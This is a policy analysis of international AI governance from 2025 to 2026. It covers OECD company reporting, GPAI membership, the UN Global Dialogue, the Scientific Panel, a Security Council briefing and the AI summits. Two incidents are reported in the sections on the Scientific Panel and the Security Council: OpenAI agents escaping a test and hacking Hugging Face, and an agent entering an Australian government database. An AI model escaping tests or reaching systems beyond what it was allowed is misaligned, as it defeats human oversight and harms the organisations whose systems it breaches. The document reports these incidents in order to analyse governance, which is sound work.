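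The number of reports grew by 40%, but almost all the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Few of the new participants have much to do with frontier AI; RATP, for example, runs the Paris metro. At the launch, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version. Fewer than half of them had reported by the end of November.

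The biggest gaps in reporting are among the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a campaign group's ranking of AI companies, placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported to the OECD in both years. Meta came fourth, xAI seventh and the French developer Mistral last, and none of the three has ever reported, although Mistral pledged to in May. The index gives credit for transparency, which partly explains why the companies that report rank higher. But a voluntary questionnaire will tend to attract companies that have something good to report, and governments probably need information most about the others.

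No Chinese developer has reported in either round. Only organisations based in an OECD or GPAI member country, or in a country that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation, may take part. China endorsed the G20's version of the principles in 2019, but that evidently does not make its companies eligible. The rule also excludes companies based in several countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. It even excludes those based in the United Arab Emirates, which sent an expert to help draft the OECD principles.

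Chinese developers do have to report some incidents to their own government. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes Chinese rules from 2023 that require generative AI providers to stop any illegal content or misuse they find, correct the problem and promptly inform the authorities. Reporting to the OECD, by contrast, is voluntary. The two systems are not connected, so an American official could read OpenAI's answers on the OECD website and have nothing comparable from DeepSeek.

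### How much the reports reveal

The OECD's (2025) analysis of the first 20 reports was fairly positive. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the reports varied widely and attributed this partly to the questionnaire's loose structure.

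Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 of the first 25 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across a whole company, ten mixed this with details of particular models and one focused on models, so readers could rarely compare them directly. Most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their safety tests but seldom gave results, and they often did not distinguish current practices from plans.

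The study's most worrying finding for frontier risk is that some of the largest developers wrote at length about their policies but were vague about how they applied them, while others gave short answers and linked to documents they had already published. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under most scrutiny had the resources to answer in detail but may have chosen to say less because of that scrutiny. A government that already reads OpenAI's published safety documents would therefore learn little from its OECD report. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors has since joined Amazon, but the findings are unflattering to large technology companies.

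The reports may be more useful to the organisations that write them. Some found that writing them helped clarify who was responsible for what and reveal gaps in their procedures. A report can also help a business customer choose between suppliers. These benefits don't depend on the OECD, and a company could get most of them from an internal audit. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed participants, mostly from Japanese companies, who objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports. Many said the framework was poorly understood even inside their own organisations, according to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*.

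Version 2.0 has made some comparisons possible. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, meaning the model together with the tools, data and other software it can reach. Assessing the whole system is useful because much of the danger from an agent comes from what it can access. These counts are based on what organisations wrote, and nobody has checked how well the practices work.

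Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Unmitigated?* that even version 2.0 of the questionnaire has no question about which risks companies face. Their study of 200 large listed companies suggests why this matters. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% publicly acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample left out several leading developers that were not publicly listed, so the figures may not hold for them. But a company that can choose which risks to discuss can easily leave out loss of control.

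EU law already requires much of this information from companies that operate in the European Union. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, and found that 80% of the OECD's questions refer to something the EU rules cover. The EU's rules are binding, but much of the documentation goes to regulators, whereas anyone can read the reports companies submit to the OECD. The OECD therefore contributes mainly by making information public and by getting answers from some companies that no such law covers.

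### Who has joined GPAI since the merger

GPAI's membership conditions are stricter than they were before the merger. An applicant country must now adhere to the OECD Recommendation itself, rather than just accept a copy of its principles. It must also show that it promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights" and can nominate experts in the subject. The secretariat reviews the country's expression of interest and may invite it to apply and attend some meetings. The application then goes to all existing members, any one of which can block it.

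At the time of the merger, the OECD (2024) said the partnership aimed to welcome new members, "including developing and emerging economies". Only Malta and Saudi Arabia, both high-income countries, have joined since, in February 2026. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) cites a 2025 North Africa Post report that Morocco was to join, but Morocco is not on the OECD's list of members.

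Saudi Arabia's admission is a good test of the conditions. It adhered to the Recommendation in June 2025 and was a GPAI member eight months later. It had clearly shown an interest in the work, having by then sent more than 60 policies to the OECD's AI observatory, the third-highest number of any country, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership*. But Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy with a poor human rights record, and the members still accepted that it met the human rights condition, so they seem to apply this condition with a good deal of political discretion.

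Middle-income countries already in GPAI have gained some influence. India chaired the partnership in 2024 and hosted its ministers again in February 2026, and the merger terms made Serbia a co-chair for 2025. Members outside the OECD, such as Brazil, India and Serbia, can also block a report or a new member of the partnership, although they have no vote in the OECD itself. At the 2026 meeting, ministers supported work on AI in agriculture and a policy toolkit for economies around the world, which GPAI is developing with countries outside its membership (GPAI, 2026). Both should interest poorer countries, though it is hard to say whether poorer members put them on the agenda.

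Countries that were outside in 2024 have gained much less. Senegal is still the only African member, and no low-income country is a member. Besides paying an annual fee of €20,000, which is unlikely to be the main obstacle, a government needs AI specialists to nominate and officials to send to two plenary meetings a year. Many poor countries have few of either. The company reports are even less representative, since Infosys is the only participant from a developing country in either round. The merger gave India and a few other countries a say in the OECD's AI work, but it has not yet brought in many others that lacked one.

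### The American position

The United States is still a member of GPAI, although in January 2026 President Trump ordered it to leave or stop funding 66 international organisations. GPAI admits members by consensus, so the United States must have accepted Malta and Saudi Arabia around the time it voted against the UN's list of AI experts. It evidently objects less to the OECD's AI work than to the UN's.

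This fits the administration's AI Action Plan, which favoured cooperation among like-minded countries. But the plan also criticised vague codes of conduct, a description that could easily apply to the Hiroshima code. The American government has so far had little reason to resist the OECD's version, because reporting is voluntary and nobody checks the answers. Seven American organisations took part in each round, but their participation isn't evidence of their government's position.

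The extent of US support is less clear. In 2024 GPAI's ministers adopted two declarations, one in New Delhi and one in Belgrade. Their February 2026 meeting produced a summary by the co-chairs, Singapore and South Korea, which did not need every member's approval. According to the summary, ministers wanted to make the company reports more accessible and increase participation. If the OECD tried to go further, for example by checking the reports or requiring test results, the United States could block it under the consensus rule. The United States joined GPAI in 2020 only after making sure that the partnership would not set standards, which suggests that it might.

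### Four ways to include China

There is no public record of China applying to join GPAI or of the members inviting it, though either may have approached the other privately. Indonesia, a candidate for OECD membership, has not joined GPAI either. Members that wanted China to participate would have four options.

| Option | Who would have to agree | What China would get |
|---|---|---|
| OECD membership | All 38 OECD members | A vote and a veto in all the OECD's work |
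| GPAI membership | All GPAI members | A vote and a veto in GPAI's work; its developers could report |
| Adherence to the AI Recommendation | Probably the OECD's members, whose Council sets the terms for non-members | No vote; its developers could report |
| Invitation to single meetings | All GPAI members for a GPAI meeting, the OECD Council for other OECD work | A chance to speak; no vote |

OECD membership would subject China to the organisation's reviews and binding decisions, but it would also let China block the OECD's work on tax, trade and everything else. Few members would accept that for the sake of AI governance.

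If China joined GPAI, its veto would cover only AI. Its officials and experts would regularly meet their American counterparts, and its developers could answer the same questions as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Saudi case suggests that the human rights condition would not necessarily keep China out. But as a member, China could block a report on, say, government surveillance, and other members might speak less openly about their own developers in front of Chinese officials. The United States, which joined partly to counter China, could also leave. GPAI would then be no better suited to addressing frontier risk than it is now, even with China as a member.

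Adherence to the principles would be a much easier way to get reports from Chinese companies. China has already endorsed the principles through the G20, so adhering would mainly add monitoring by the OECD. Members would keep all their votes. A Chinese developer could use an OECD listing to advertise safety practices that no one had checked, but so could an American one. China may see little point in adhering to a text it did not help write, especially since the company reports are supposed to help "align AI development with democratic values", as the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* puts it.

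The OECD could also change who is allowed to report. Bogen and colleagues recommend admitting companies from every country that supports the Hiroshima process. Members could go further and accept companies from any country that has endorsed the G20 AI Principles. The OECD already treats endorsement of the G20/OECD Corporate Governance Principles as equivalent to adherence, which offers a precedent. Chinese companies could then take part without any new commitment by their government, though they would probably still want its permission.

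Inviting China to a single meeting would be the easiest option to reverse. Under the merger terms in GPAI's concept note, the plenary can admit a non-member country as an observer, and ministers can invite one to discuss a particular subject. Members could therefore hold one session with China on a subject such as how governments learn about serious AI incidents, and do the rest of their work without China. They would give up very little and might learn something about Chinese practice that isn't in any company report.

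This option still needs consensus, so any member, including the United States, could block it. China would also have to agree to take part as a guest. It has a vote equal to America's in the UN and the support of many developing countries there, whereas in GPAI it would face dozens of governments that had set the agenda without it and could decide not to invite it back. China might reasonably prefer to discuss the same subject in another forum.

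## The UN bodies in use, July to December 2026

China would be a guest at an OECD meeting on AI, but it has the same rights as every other member in the UN's new AI bodies. The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. The Security Council took up frontier AI in September. In November, a committee of the General Assembly split over a Russian resolution that was meant to support the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel.

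### Two days in Geneva

More than 3,000 people attended the dialogue on 6 and 7 July, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had consulted governments and others since January and received about 1,600 written contributions. IT-Online reported that Tammsaar hoped the meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter.

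The organisers arranged the discussion under four themes:

- the opportunities of AI and its social, economic and cultural effects
- the divides between countries in skills, access and infrastructure
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and how compatible national approaches are
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

The thematic sessions began with invited speakers, followed by remarks from governments and other participants who had signed up in advance. The co-chairs could draw on these remarks for their summary. Ministers and heads of delegation also had two plenary segments for national statements, which the programme on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* scheduled for two hours on the first day and an hour and a half on the second. If all 163 delegations had spoken in those segments, each would have had about 77 seconds. Some could also speak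 in the thematic sessions, but this format suits prepared statements and gives governments little chance to question one another.

### How much of the dialogue concerned frontier risk

Only the third theme dealt directly with safety. The United Nations' recording *Thematic discussion 3* lasts just under three hours. The Scientific Panel also had an hour on the first morning to present its report, so frontier risk had at most about four hours of the programme outside the general statements.

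It probably had much less, because "safe, secure and trustworthy" covers almost anything that can go wrong with AI. Five civil society coalitions published joint recommendations in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). Under the safety theme, they asked for openness about training data, fair performance across groups of people, labels for AI-generated content and action against sexual deepfakes. They also wanted a ban on AI systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but they listed it under human rights.

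Development had a more secure place in the programme. The second day included a special segment in which UN agencies presented an online guide to their AI work. An official from a country with few AI specialists could use the guide at once but could do very little about an unsafe model in California or Hangzhou. *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a machine-generated UN transcript, records UNESCO's representative saying that the UN system had 623 AI capacity-building initiatives. Only 87 of them involved more than one UN body.

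The co-chairs' summary has the same emphasis. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence". The first is that AI could help countries develop if they weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit. The third is that governments and companies must respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system and protect children in particular. The fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone, and that the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

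None of the four areas mentions frontier models, catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The closest they come is the phrase about weighing opportunities against risks, which any government could accept. Delegations may still have raised frontier risk in Geneva, since the co-chairs were describing where they saw views converging. The co-chairs may have seen no agreement on frontier risk, or too few delegations with a view on it. The summary is also their own and governments did not negotiate it, so even a strong sentence on frontier risk would not have committed any government to anything.

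### What participants thought of it

The fullest assessment is *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* by Aneja and Gupta (2026), two researchers at Digital Futures Lab. They praised the choice of co-chairs from two small countries and the open preparations, in which the organisers asked people what the dialogue could add to existing forums. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

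They mainly complained that the dialogue rarely identified who was responsible for the harms it discussed. Speakers acknowledged that a few companies dominate AI, but paid limited attention to frontier developers' role in building dangerous systems. Military uses and domestic surveillance were also largely missing. The dialogue's mandate excludes military AI but not surveillance, which many of the participating governments practise.

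The civil society coalitions had more practical grievances, which a second meeting could fix. They said that women and Indigenous peoples had too few speakers, and that governments and other participants had few opportunities to talk to each other directly. They also asked the organisers to confirm speakers properly and to stop changing the format of panels in the last two weeks before a meeting.

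Aneja and Gupta also regretted that the United States had stayed away. Yet they want the dialogue to move towards mandatory disclosure by frontier companies and enforceable "red lines", which is what the American government says it fears from the UN. Following their advice would make the dialogue more useful to people who want to hold companies to account, but it would also give the United States a better reason to stay away. The United States might lose interest in opposing a dialogue that kept to general statements, but it would have little reason to attend.

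### What the Scientific Panel published

The panel published its first report, a preliminary one, on 1 July, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). The experts had produced it less than five months after the General Assembly appointed them, and they were blunter than the co-chairs would be. UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance* quotes their warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious ...". They also warned that the technology was developing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt to it.

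The panel's second publication, a thematic brief on misalignment in AI agents, bears more closely on frontier risk. The panel issued it in September, as the General Assembly opened its new session. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the brief described how agents built by OpenAI had escaped a test in July and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

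About two months after the incident, the experts used their freedom to write such a brief. They named the company, which partly answers the complaint that the UN discusses harms without saying who caused them. But the brief came after the incident, so it was not the early warning described in the first drafts of the panel's mandate. The panel had no access to developers' records, so it presumably had to rely on what OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers had disclosed.

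States' reactions to this work are harder to judge. The resolution does not require them to approve the panel's reports, so they held no vote or line-by-line negotiation that would have revealed their objections. Aneja and Gupta heard participants in the Geneva discussions repeat the report's main concern, that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to manage its risks. France invited the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, to brief the Security Council. None of this shows that a government changed its policy because of the panel. The next annual report should be a better test, since the United Nations says the report will inform the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

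### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. France used its monthly presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting of ministers on AI and international security, which its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired. The Council had discussed AI before, but according to the Center on International Cooperation this was its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems.

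France had to show that the subject belonged in the Council. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that can be used for both peaceful and harmful ends. This case was narrower than the general one Russia had doubted a year before. It also helped France that, on the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

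Bengio and the heads of three American companies briefed the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes what each of them wanted. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Bengio called for licences for frontier AI.

| Speaker | Main concern | Requests to governments |
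|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Scientific Panel | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, loss of control | Licensing; a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Systems that humans cannot meaningfully control | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing threats |
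| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Biological weapons, loss of control | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common tests; notice of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and countries | Global standards for disclosing incidents; full records of what agents did; more open-source AI |

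The four disagreed about a lot, but they all wanted some system for reporting AI incidents. Delangue wanted to spread AI more widely and warned against frightening stories about it, while Bengio favours a licensing system that would restrict who may build the most capable models. The Advisory Body had proposed a similar reporting system for the dialogue, but negotiators dropped it in 2025. Altman and Amodei also had commercial interests at stake, because large companies can usually meet a common standard more easily than small rivals can, though companies rarely ask the Security Council to supervise them.

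The American government rejected the idea. President Trump had called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" the day before (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme' as Amodei and Altman head*). Michael Kratsios, again speaking for the United States in the Council, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global structures (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). He also said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This objection to where talks might lead is narrower than the view an American diplomat had expressed in February, that the UN should concentrate on other subjects. It leaves some room for a dialogue that never produces rules. But the United States is a permanent member of the Council and attends almost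 everything there, so its presence in September is weaker evidence of its attitude than its absence from Geneva.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. This position was easy to hold that day because all three companies taking part were American, so no Chinese developer had to explain its safety record to the Council.

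The disagreement among members extended beyond the United States and China. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, argued that governments could not ignore companies asking for help to prevent a disaster. But he planned to seek a single set of global safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, rather than through the Council. Russia's deputy representative said that each state should decide its own controls, and that any dialogue should be inclusive, between governments and based on consensus.

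The meeting was a briefing, and neither the Associated Press nor Xinhua reported any resolution or agreed statement. In bilateral talks the same week, American and Chinese officials were discussing a way to notify each other of AI incidents, which was close to what the briefers had asked for. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group told the Associated Press that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" on AI but that nobody had excluded it.

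### What the veto leaves possible

The veto does not prevent the Security Council from discussing frontier AI. Under the UN Charter, procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, need nine of fifteen votes, and no permanent member can veto them. France could therefore call the September meeting even though the American government disliked the subject, and a later president of the Council could call another. The Council has continued to hear from companies. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) notes in a related item that a Microsoft executive told the Council in November that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered security weakness into a working attack.

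Any permanent member could veto a binding resolution, but an abstention would not block it. The United States, China and Russia could therefore let a text pass without liking it, provided each disliked it less than the embarrassment of vetoing it.

Amodei's idea of a ban on AI-designed biological weapons might meet that condition. Resolution 1540 of 2004 is a precedent. In it, the Council unanimously required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI would oblige governments to act against the misuse of models. It would probably let each government decide what its own developers must do before releasing a model, since Russia says this is a national matter and the United States rejects global controls. Loss of control of a model would be harder still to cover, because the rules would have to apply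 to the developers themselves.

The Council can also adopt a statement by its president, which is weaker than a resolution but needs the consent of all fifteen members. It may not get that consent on AI. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, only France, Denmark and Greece joined a statement on AI and international peace that Slovenia issued at the end of 2025. Of those four countries, only France had a veto.

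### Why supporters of the UN bodies voted against supporting them

In November Russia brought a draft resolution on AI to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes every UN member. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian AI and supported the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. Nine months earlier, only the United States and Paraguay had voted against the panel's list of experts.

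Reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes, relaying a UN press release of 25 November, gives 47, and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. The higher figure is more likely to be right because it brings the number of states taking part to 183, in line with the 183 or 184 in the committee's votes on sandstorms and on trade at the same meeting. With 42 abstentions, the total would be only 178.

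Little in the text itself seems to explain the split. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reports that the text had 13 paragraphs, left out military AI and said that states should respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The American resolution of 2024, which everyone accepted, included the same principle on human rights. The objectors mostly complained about the process.

| State or group | Position | Reason given |
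|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union, represented by Ireland | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before real discussions had begun |
| United Kingdom | Against | The need for a vote showed that there was no consensus |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |
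| Mexico | For | It supported the draft but wanted states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the two bodies |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no guaranteed money to take part properly in the second dialogue |

The European objection makes sense. The two bodies already had a mandate, so they did not need a second resolution to work, and a new text could change how governments understood the first one. The separate process that Ireland mentioned is probably the coming review of the Global Digital Compact, which may settle whether the panel and the dialogue continue. A government that wants to keep both has good reason to stop one group of states from shaping that decision early.

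The sponsors probably increased opposition to the draft. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua joined Russia in proposing it, days after Russia had held up the weapons conference in Geneva by blocking its agenda. The UN's account, as EconoTimes relays it, includes no objections on these grounds. But many Western governments would suspect a hidden purpose in almost any Russian resolution on AI, and a procedural complaint would let them oppose it politely.

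Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Western governments were using tricks to delay important decisions. According to Vesti, a Russian state broadcaster, he argued that AI should not be the monopoly of a few states or companies and that developing countries needed more access to it. Greater access for developing countries has wide support in the Assembly, and Western governments have accepted similar wording before. Russia's case on procedure was weaker, because it had told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI must rest on consensus. Two months later it took a text on that dialogue to a vote, which it won with 58% of the votes cast.

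Mexico and Zambia show that the result was not simply the West against everyone else. Mexico shared part of the European worry but voted yes, evidently because it thought a reservation on the record was enough protection. Zambia's problem was money, since travel for poorer delegations still depends on donations. The resolution praised the participation of developing countries but did not fund it, so it offered Zambia very little, though a vote against it would have looked like opposition to the dialogue.

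Forty-six other states also abstained. Even if all 79 votes in favour had come from the Group of 77, over 50 of its members would not have voted for the text. Russia and Belarus voted in favour but don't belong to the group, so the true number must be higher. Despite American warnings about central control of AI, the text was mild and non-binding, and fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it. Its sponsors also fell short of the 91 votes they would have needed for a two-thirds majority.

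Kommersant reports that the full Assembly will consider the draft in December. The Assembly usually confirms what a committee has approved because the same states sit in both, although the vote counts can shift. The outcome matters more for the two bodies than for the draft itself. They began with a resolution that no government blocked, but their supporters now disagree in public about who may speak for the bodies.

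### A young forum or a limited one

It would be unfair to judge the Global Dialogue by its first meeting, because the experts had only a preliminary report to present and the co-chairs had to invent the format. In 2027 their successors could give frontier risk its own session, cut the national statements and ask each government to describe one serious incident. The resolution does not forbid any of these changes. The second dialogue also has a harder task, because its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings", so delegations will have to say which sentences they can accept.

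Other limits will remain even as the bodies gain experience. The two-day cap will stay unless the Assembly lifts it, and most members will still care more about skills and computing power than about tests for dangerous models. They are right to say so in a forum where they have equal rights. A more experienced organiser could manage the time better but could not get 163 delegations to adopt the concerns of two.

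Evidence from the rest of the UN suggests that a body's size limits how deeply it can discuss a subject. The 40 experts on the panel could publish a detailed account of one company's failure. The fifteen members of the Security Council heard specific proposals on testing, verification and incident reports. The 163 delegations in Geneva produced four areas of agreement that mention none of these. The comparison is imperfect because the panel does not represent governments and the Council met after a summer of alarming incidents, when any forum might have been more specific. But it is evidence that at least some UN bodies can discuss frontier risk in depth.

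The Security Council's smaller membership did not help it decide anything, because American policy was the obstacle and the United States has a veto. It also did not lead to a real exchange between the two main powers. Kratsios and Fu each made a statement, but as far as the reports show, neither government asked the other what its developers had found.

The clearest test of the dialogue will come in New York in May 2027. If the common understandings include even a shared definition of an AI incident, which Bengio has already requested, the dialogue will have added something that the companies and experts want and that poorer countries could also use. Governments could write that definition without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. If they can't agree on one after receiving the panel's full report, more time is unlikely to help.

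## Forums outside the UN and the OECD, 2023 to 2026

When the UN's Global Dialogue first met in July 2026, governments had already been discussing the risks of frontier AI elsewhere for more than two and a half years. In November 2023 Britain invited 27 other countries and the European Union to a summit at Bletchley Park. As host, Britain could include China without asking the OECD's members and leave out Russia, which it could not have done in the General Assembly. Other governments have since used the same freedom to choose participants to set up a scientific report, a network of testing bodies, an organisation in Shanghai and a direct channel between the United States and China.

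### Four summits

Bletchley was the narrowest of the four AI summits. About 150 people attended, and most sessions on the first day covered misuse of frontier models, unexpected jumps in their abilities, loss of control, or what governments and developers should do about these. All 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included the United States and China, whose 2024 UN resolutions contained nothing as direct.

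China took part in only some of the summit. Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, had asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation. He refused, but he reserved part of the second day for a smaller group without China. In that group, ten countries and the European Union agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before and after release.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusion to the theme of safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised in a joint statement to work on thresholds for severe risk. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign. The most specific result came from sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI from China, which promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model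 if they could not keep its risk below that level. Neither the OECD's principles nor the General Assembly's resolutions on AI include such a commitment. But each company sets its own threshold, and nobody can penalise a company that ignores it.

France, together with India, hosted the third summit in February 2025. France invited more than 100 countries and called it the AI Action Summit. Its five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety was part of the trust theme. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical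 detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes at India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. Michael Kratsios said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but it could still endorse the declaration because the text was voluntary and included no specific commitment on frontier models. The companies' pledges had changed too, with developers now promising to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These promises are useful to a labour ministry or a Hindi speaker, but they don't address when a company should hold back a dangerous model.

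| Summit | Invited | Signed the widest government text | Notable refusals | Place of frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the host, and the EU | All of them | None | Most of the agenda |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A similar group | 27 countries and the EU | China | One of three themes, and the main company pledges |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 100 countries | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, United Kingdom | Part of one theme in five |
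| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 100 countries | 88 countries and organisations | None of the leading AI powers | Part of one theme in seven |

The trend is clear enough, although counting themes is a crude measure because organisers can give one theme far more time than another. The longer guest list was only one cause. France had chosen its broad agenda before it knew who would sign, and the US administration changed three weeks before the Paris summit.

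The guests' preferences probably mattered as well. In the written consultations before the UN's dialogue in Geneva, governments were the only group of respondents to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). If most governments care more about access to AI than about its most extreme risks, any forum that invites most governments will tend to shift its focus toward access, whether or not it belongs to the UN.

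The AI summits have no permanent staff, so nobody has the job of checking whether signatories did what they promised at the previous summit. Each host can start again with its own priorities. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on what scientists know about the most advanced AI, and Britain provided the secretariat. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two short updates also came out in late 2025 because the science was moving too fast for a yearly report.

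About 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated people to an advisory panel, which included an expert from China. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. Bengio could therefore recruit about 100 researchers without the limit of two per country that the General Assembly later imposed on the UN's Scientific Panel. The report covers only the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and the ways to manage those risks, while the UN panel has to deal with everything from child safety to the environment.

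Despite this freedom, the writers have no more access to companies than the UN's experts do. Both groups review existing evidence and have no right to see a developer's internal tests. The report was also affected by politics. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, as Bengio confirmed to TIME. In the same month, it voted against the membership of the UN panel. The US government could not stop either group from publishing, but both now assess the AI industry without the endorsement of its most important home government.

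The two reports overlap a good deal. Participants in a July 2026 discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, noticed that both cover biosecurity, disruption to jobs and threats to individual autonomy, and that both find gaps in how developers measure risks before release. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Some of this is duplication, but the UN panel had to write its first report quickly, which would have been much harder without earlier surveys of the same science.

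### The network of safety institutes

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body with technical staff who can test models themselves. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link such institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

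The institutes have tested models together, for example to check whether safeguards work equally well in different languages and to learn how to evaluate AI agents. Some members also have access to models that neither the UN nor the OECD can offer. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American institute has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. These agreements are between companies and one government, so the rest of the network presumably learns only what that government chooses to share.

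The American institute may also be losing influence at home. A presidential order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new frontier model before release, but it puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. The agency that houses the institute will only be consulted. If the most sensitive information goes to intelligence officials instead, the institute will have less to share with its foreign partners.

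In 2025, the network and its two best-known members dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the technical work fairly well, and it probably made membership easier to defend in Washington. It also fits a narrower task, in which members can agree on how to measure whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon without agreeing on how much help is acceptable.

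China has never belonged to the network. In February 2025, during the Paris summit, a group of Chinese research institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In July 2026, at the UN telecommunications agency's summit in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks, as Tanner and colleagues record.

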